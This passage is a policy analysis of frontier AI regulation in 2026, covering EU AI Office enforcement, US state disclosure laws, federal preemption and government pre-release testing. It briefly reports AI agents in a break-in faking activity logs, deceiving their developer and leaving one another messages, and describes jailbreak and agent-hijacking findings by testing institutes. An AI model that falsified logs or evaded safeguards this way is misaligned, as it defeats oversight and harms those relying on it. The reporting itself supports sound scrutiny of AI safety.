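In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The requests concerned the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

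Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, because an unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Even if the Commission loses that argument, the requests may still be useful, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU and the Commission can ask how they secure and monitor those models. It can also fine a company for a misleading answer, even if it can't issue a fine for the break-in.

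By early December, the Commission had apparently not announced a fine, a restriction or a formal Article 92 evaluation of any general-purpose model.

### Enough people?

A Commission official said the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 people on the safety team and 34 on the regulation and compliance team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Stan, also in July, said the unit that evaluates models had 36. More than 30 companies are answering the August requests, so the safety team has roughly one person for each reply, and staff also have to read Model Reports and test models.

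The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 new staff joined the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people. Pour Demain, a policy group, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That figure is only one group's estimate, but the gap suggests that the Office will have to choose its cases carefully.

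Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. Ten people could follow one frontier developer closely, whereas one person per company could do little more than check that it had submitted its paperwork. But under this approach, a smaller firm with a dangerous model might receive no attention until something went wrong.

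Money for staff would not solve the whole problem. Christoph notes that there are even fewer qualified independent evaluators than officials, and the Office has to compete with the developers to hire them.

### Too slow or too strict?

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post and said the AI Office should use its powers more actively. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, described Europe's response as "silence". Researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission before August, arguing that the system's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet, whose organisation was among them, thinks the first three to six months will shape enforcement for years.

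Benifei was right that the Commission had been slow to find out, but it had no enforcement powers when the attack happened. Fining companies would not by itself have helped officials learn of the attack sooner. Earlier warning depends on incident reports, whistleblowers and staff who understand the information they receive.

Pressure in the other direction comes partly from Washington. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". There is also concern within Europe, because many businesses there build products on American models, and an order to restrict one would disrupt them as well as its developer. Cornelißen advises software teams to treat the loss of a model in the EU as a project risk and to prepare a substitute.

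Concern about competitiveness is a good reason to avoid unnecessary paperwork and sudden withdrawals, but a weaker one for not investigating the largest developers, since European firms that rely on their models also suffer if those models are unsafe. The Digital SME Alliance's complaint suggests that not all smaller companies want a passive regulator.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not sufficient. Dialogue can fix a fault within weeks, while a contested fine might take years. But outsiders cannot see what the Office asked for in a private meeting or whether the company agreed, so they cannot tell whether the Office is supervising patiently or is reluctant to act.

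The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, its law for online platforms, is a rough benchmark. Duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. It is therefore unremarkable that the AI Office has produced no fines after four months. The lack of any announced formal proceedings is a little more significant, although the platform team was larger and had experience from competition cases. A published decision making one developer's commitments binding, or an evaluation using the full access the rules allow, would be better evidence of the AI Office's willingness to act than more questionnaires.

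## Disclosure laws in US states and the dispute over federal preemption

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the binding rules written for frontier developers come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a disclosure law. These laws require developers to publish their safety policies, follow them and report serious incidents, but they do not set a level of safety, so a developer can comply even if its policy is weak.

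*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes disclosure laws as a response to the evidence dilemma over when to regulate. These laws let companies design their own safeguards, require them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards, and give public bodies a role in checking their claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to decide what to require next.

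### California's SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener first proposed a stricter bill for California, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to Mission Local. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

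Developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds have four main duties:

- **Framework.** The developer publishes a safety framework and follows it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
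- **Release report.** By the day it releases a new model, the developer publishes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part.
- **Internal use.** It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- **Honesty.** It must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about its compliance, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

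The duty on internal use applies only if the developer has made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company can reduce what it must report under such a rule by assessing less, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for assessments.

A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must publish a basic release report and report incidents, but the penalty clause names only large developers.

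SB 53 does not cover Northmere's hacking model. The model was trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts it in the EU's systemic-risk class but is only about a ninth of California's threshold. If Northmere trains a much larger successor and its revenue also passes the law's revenue threshold, it must publish the hacking score at which it would add safeguards. Northmere would set that score itself, and could choose 40 or 80.

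If a thief then copied the weights of Northmere's new model, California would require a report only if the theft resulted in death or bodily injury, or if the harm was catastrophic. Northmere would not have to tell the state if a gang used the model to steal $100 million. The EU's Code of Practice, however, would require a first report within five days of discovering that the weights had been stolen.

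A developer must report a qualifying incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

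The weakness of these protections is their narrow coverage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains Northmere's servers and notices agents leaving one another messages might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer who reports a violation, but the agents' behavior may be dangerous without breaking any law.

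### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the Act close to SB 53, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The amending bill, from the New York State Senate (2026), uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. The main difference is in administration. New York will have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by developers. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. California's emergency office has no comparable general power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53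 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that RAISE, unlike California's law, applies only to models that companies develop or operate at least partly in New York.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state's law is the first in the country to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met its publication duties. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

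| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
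| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff | None in the Act | Safety staff |
| Statement of who owns the developer | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

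In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the last row.

### California's first year

The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported in California. Developers file reports through a confidential portal, which the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. Cal OES must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries in 2027.

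The Hugging Face break-in was the first prominent test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Snow's answer may have been right given what officials knew then, but later evidence weakens it. The attack could be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI, which Arnold and Llerena thought was unclear in July. In late August, METR's investigation found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, which makes deception much easier to argue. The remaining dispute is whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a state official can hardly judge that without the kind of information a report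 would provide.

Even a mandatory report might have added little to OpenAI's voluntary account, which was far more detailed than SB 53 requires. The law requires a report to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and giving agencies the power to investigate afterwards.

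California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack. He had told Reuters in February that his office was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The office's best-known AI case at the time concerned sexualised images from xAI's Grok chatbot, not catastrophic risk. By early December, Bonta had apparently not announced a penalty under SB 53.

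The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's audits might have exposed the weak test environment, but an auditor might also have missed what OpenAI's own engineers missed.

### Does publication discipline developers?

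Supporters of disclosure laws expect a company to behave more carefully once its promises are public. This will happen only if the promises are specific enough to break, outsiders can detect a breach, and someone acts on it. OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, tested all three conditions.

It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company's framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods,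 and that this model did not have it.

OpenAI's framework was more specific than a promise to "act responsibly", so an outsider could identify a possible breach. But OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the original wording was clear. SB 53 requires a framework to cover certain subjects but doesn't specify how precise it must be. New York asks developers to describe their practices "in detail" and has an office that could define what this means.

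OpenAI's clarification also raises a problem of timing, because SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework. The text seems to allow a company to relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed version, and publish the change several weeks later.

To check for a breach, the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's public framework with its public safety report. But it could not determine whether the model had long-range autonomy, because OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and said it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

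The same difficulty arose in August, when OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). This is evidence that a published threshold can change what a company does. But OpenAI had promised in its 2025 framework to halt further development at the "Critical" level, and outsiders could not tell whether pausing "some" work kept that promise.

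Voluntary access does not fully solve the problem either. When OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, it limited them to an 18-day period, although the company had noticed irregular activity weeks before that period began. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. If it sued, good faith could excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI but not a failure to follow its framework, because SB 53 penalises that separately. The maximum penalty of $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum is about 11 days of sales. A public finding that the company had broken its commitments might cost it more in lost customers than the fine.

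A company can also respond to the law by promising less. If Northmere promises outside testing before every release, it risks a penalty each time it skips a test, but it can remove almost all of that risk by promising tests only "where appropriate". Zhu's comparison of framework versions shows that companies already weaken commitments, and KQED reports a similar warning from the Future of Life Institute. SB 53 makes these changes more visible but does not forbid them.

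Disclosure has therefore made some breaches easier to allege but not much easier to prove. Defenders of disclosure can reasonably answer that prescriptive rules would have their own failures. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for beginning with disclosure, but it does not justify making outsiders take a developer's word for its own compliance.

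### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act on what developers publish without any new AI law, because it enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible consumer-protection violations that it had begun that summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

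A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If Northmere advertised that independent experts tested every model and then skipped the tests, the FTC could bring a case even if the model hurt no one. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Careless testing that exposed customers' private data might qualify.

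This law is flexible and covers developers of any size, including those below the states' thresholds. It is less suited to catastrophic risk. A customer choosing a writing assistant may never have read the developer's policy on biological weapons, so the FTC could struggle to show that a false statement there affected the purchase. For a first violation, the agency also usually seeks an order to change the practice, and the company faces civil penalties only if it disobeys that order. Even so, Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

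### The federal challenge to state laws

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state rules by passing a statute that conflicts with them or expressly forbids them. A president cannot preempt state law alone, and a federal agency needs authority from Congress to do so.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the order is meant to avoid "50 discordant" state standards. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had already suggested that it might use its powers to override state AI laws. A week after the order, California Attorney General Bonta joined 23 attorneys general in opposing the FCC's suggestion,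 according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

The Justice Department has since intervened against Colorado's AI law, which aims to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado's law concerns how businesses use AI, so a federal victory there would not by itself decide whether California can require developers to publish their safety frameworks.

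Congress could settle the dispute over preemption. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It has not been formally introduced, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). In June, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported opposition from industry, civil-society and labour groups. Three other federal proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

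On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking Congress to let the government set binding safety standards, to require independent audits and to preserve the states' right to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). California legislators have introduced bills on independent oversight and on AI that improves itself. Some of these bills could conflict with the Great American AI Act, according to Newsweek.

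### One national rule or a federal floor?

Supporters of a single federal rule argue first that complying with separate state laws is expensive. A developer that sells the same model nationwide must follow every state's law at once, and its lawyers must work out how each new statute differs from the last. A large state can also shape products for people elsewhere who never voted for its legislators. Lawmakers estimate that the three states with frontier AI laws account for roughly 40% of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reports for Capitol News Illinois.

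The federal government also has expertise that states lack. Arnold and Llerena point out that it will often be the central actor on national security, where states may not have the resources or the legitimacy to make decisions. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that federal regulation was the better approach.

The cost argument is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general, because the three states copied one template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the states have in effect created a national compliance standard. A developer could meet all three incident deadlines by reporting to each state within 72 hours. The statutes also let California and New York accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as their own, and let Illinois accept a federal substitute for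 its whole law if that substitute includes equivalent audits.

The states also value uniform rules. California's SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. The states therefore object to federal preemption mainly because of what would replace their laws.

Under a federal floor, Congress would set minimum duties and states could add to them. Congress could then see how a rule works in one state before applying it nationwide. Illinois's experience will show whether yearly audits find problems that published frameworks do not reveal, and New York's will show whether a specialist office gets better information than California's emergency agency. The drawback is that state requirements could still differ. If ten states each added a different test, a developer's safety team might spend its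 time on repetitive paperwork.

Congress could reduce that cost without banning stronger state laws, for instance by creating one incident form and one federal portal that passes reports to the states. Overriding the substantive duties that states impose is easier to justify if the federal duties are at least as strong. If Congress instead copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, Illinois would lose its audit requirement, possibly before any audits had begun.

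## Government testing before release

Under the state disclosure laws, officials depend on what a developer publishes or reports. In pre-release review, a government gets access to the model itself before the public does, with or without the legal power to stop the release. Suppose a government institute asks to test Northmere's hacking model. Northmere's position depends on which kind of review this is:

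- **Testing by invitation.** Northmere can decline without penalty. If it agrees and the results are alarming, it can still release the model.
- **Testing as a condition of a benefit.** Northmere can decline but then loses something it wants, such as a government contract.
- **Testing with a power to refuse.** Northmere cannot release the model until a public body agrees, just as a drug company cannot sell a new medicine without approval. This is authorisation.

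Britain and the United States both began with testing by invitation. During 2026, the American system became much harder to classify.

### How the two institutes get access

The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute entitles it to access unreleased models, so it negotiates access with each developer.

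CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also works through agreements. Its first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the older agreements were renegotiated to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI plan.

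Both institutes focus on dangers to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They measure what a model can do, usually with sets of tasks like Northmere's hundred flawed programs. They also look for jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get past the model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

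Developers usually get the results first and in the most detail. In 2025, for example, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, and it told the public about them weeks later.

### What the tests have found

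UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. For cyberattacks, the institute graded tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025, the institute tested the first model that could complete some expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. It also measured tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and found that the length of task models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months, or almost tripling each year.

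The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but they were becoming harder to find. Its testers needed about ten minutes to find one in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

In April 2026, UK AISI published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. It also completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten tries. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

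CAISI's most detailed public results concern models that anyone can download. In September 2025, it compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission for these tests, so Americans have more detailed government findings about DeepSeek's safeguards than about those of many models they use at work.

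### Limits of the tests

Testers learn little from a failed attack about attacks they did not try. Suppose a jailbreak works once in every 1,000 attempts and each attempt is independent. Testers who try it 300 times have about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of never seeing it work. Criminals who try it 10,000 times are almost certain to succeed at least once. More testing time helps, but a government institute will never make as many attempts as the model's users.

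Tests also cover only the dangers officials choose to look for. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy criticise the American review process for focusing on cyber capabilities. They want it to also cover biological and chemical risks, AI that speeds up AI research, and models that a company never plans to release. OpenAI's IM1, which carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, was one of those unreleased models.

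Nor can a test establish how much risk is acceptable. This became the main dispute over Anthropic's next models.

### The order that Trump postponed

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden-era order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. His administration reconsidered after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners. By early May, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that some officials wanted the government to get access to models first but not have the power to block their release.

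Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May that would have let companies voluntarily give the government access to their models up to 90 days before wider release, according to the draft published in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, according to Lawfare. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and was worried about competition with China, CyberScoop reported. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks were among those who had opposed the draft, and that OpenAI had supported it.

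### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 contains the main provisions on frontier models. Officials had 60 days to do two things.

They had to create a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models qualify.

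They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days", and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will use the model early. The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer than that. Thirty days is a third of the draft's maximum and only slightly longer than the 20 business days the EU's Code of Practice suggests for testers.

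Under Section 3(c), officials cannot treat Section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but they can still use powers they have under other laws. Section 5 expressly preserves those powers. It also provides that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that felt forced to seek approval could not sue on the basis of Section 3(c) alone.

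### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the government used one of those other laws. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected cyber defenders. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

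The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Before launch, the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic argued that Amazon's technique was narrow and revealed only minor flaws. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report.

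Those comparisons are a strong argument that the jailbreak added little danger, but Anthropic ran them itself and had a commercial interest in the outcome. The government did not publish its reasoning, but a senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The two sides may therefore have disagreed about Anthropic's conduct as well as the jailbreak.

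On 26 June, the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but its summary gives no figures from CAISI's tests.

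The legal basis for the order is disputed. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The department had not previously treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Congress is considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests some legislators think the department lacks that power now. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

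### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The two White House offices that handle cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the government's first request to restrict an American model before its launch.

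On 26 June, OpenAI gave about 20 government-approved companies access to GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI proposed names and officials responded, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had agreed because this was the best route to a broad release within weeks, but that such a process should not become the long-term default.

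CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official objected: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

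The White House's description is hard to reconcile with what others involved said. Altman told his staff that officials were approving customers, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported. The official may have meant only that no law required OpenAI to get permission, which seems to be true.

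On 17 July, CNBC reported that the government was also taking over decisions about who could join the companies' early-access programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Accounts of CNBC's story differ on how far this had gone. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) said that partner lists already needed government approval, while Quartz (2026) described the administration as "moving to take control" through a new programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary. CNBC relied on unnamed sources, but their account resembles how officials had vetted GPT-5.6's first customers.

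### The August framework

The White House said it finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August, and staff went through it with companies on 4 August. The White House had not published the text by mid-October. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who spoke to reporters, especially for Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

According to those accounts, the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review of up to 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several agencies take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the results more relevant to what customers will get. However, officials may then not see a model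 during the months when only the developer's staff are using it.

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Supporters of open models feared that a review would slow American developers who publish their weights. The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall published weights, so a test before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one.

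Even if the framework had included open models, it would not have brought in the leading Chinese ones, because their developers have little reason to cooperate with American security agencies. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Other experts told Axios that it could give Chinese developers an advantage, because many of the best open models are Chinese and face no comparable review.

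### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, the think tank's vice president for technology policy, argues that the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when companies can release them. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and has since criticized its recent decisions, calls this an "informal" licensing regime, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor" one.

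Licensing is another name for authorisation, so the claim depends on whether developers really needed permission. The answer differs between the episodes of 2026.

| Episode | What happened | Could the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic chose to restrict access | There was no order to refuse |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce required a licence for foreign users | Only by winning in court or persuading Commerce to change the order |
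| GPT-5.6, June and July | Officials asked for a limited release and vetted customers | Legally yes, but OpenAI did not try |
| Framework, from August | Developers can offer closed models for up to 30 days of review | Legally yes |

The treatment of Fable 5 comes closest to licensing. The government imposed a licence requirement, which led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide, and the model returned only after officials were satisfied. But the order came three days after release and targeted one company, so it worked more like a recall than approval before release.

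GPT-5.6 is the better test of Conner's argument, because officials limited its release in advance without using any known legal power. For those 13 days, OpenAI behaved as a company would under a licensing law. Whether it was forced to do so depends on what officials would have done if it had refused. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cited a source who said officials had warned the company against releasing the model without approval, but the article does not establish what penalty, if any, they had in mind.

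The evidence therefore supports calling the June restrictions licensing in practice. It is not enough to show that every new frontier model now needs permission, because the rules since August are secret.

### What can make a voluntary system compulsory

Procurement gives the government influence over any company that wants to sell to it. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term for a supplier that could endanger sensitive data, and barred it from defence work. It then left the company out of a set of AI agreements, DW reported. The label followed a dispute over using Anthropic's models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It shows that officials will use contracts as leverage in a dispute with a developer, though not that they punish companies for refusing tests. Developers also have leverage, since by May the White House was looking for ways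 for agencies to use Anthropic's new models despite the label.

The clearest evidence is for export controls, which the Commerce Department used to take two models off the market within hours. They are also a powerful threat against any developer with foreign customers or staff, which includes all the large ones. If a court rules that remote access is not an export, this threat will become much weaker unless Congress changes the law.

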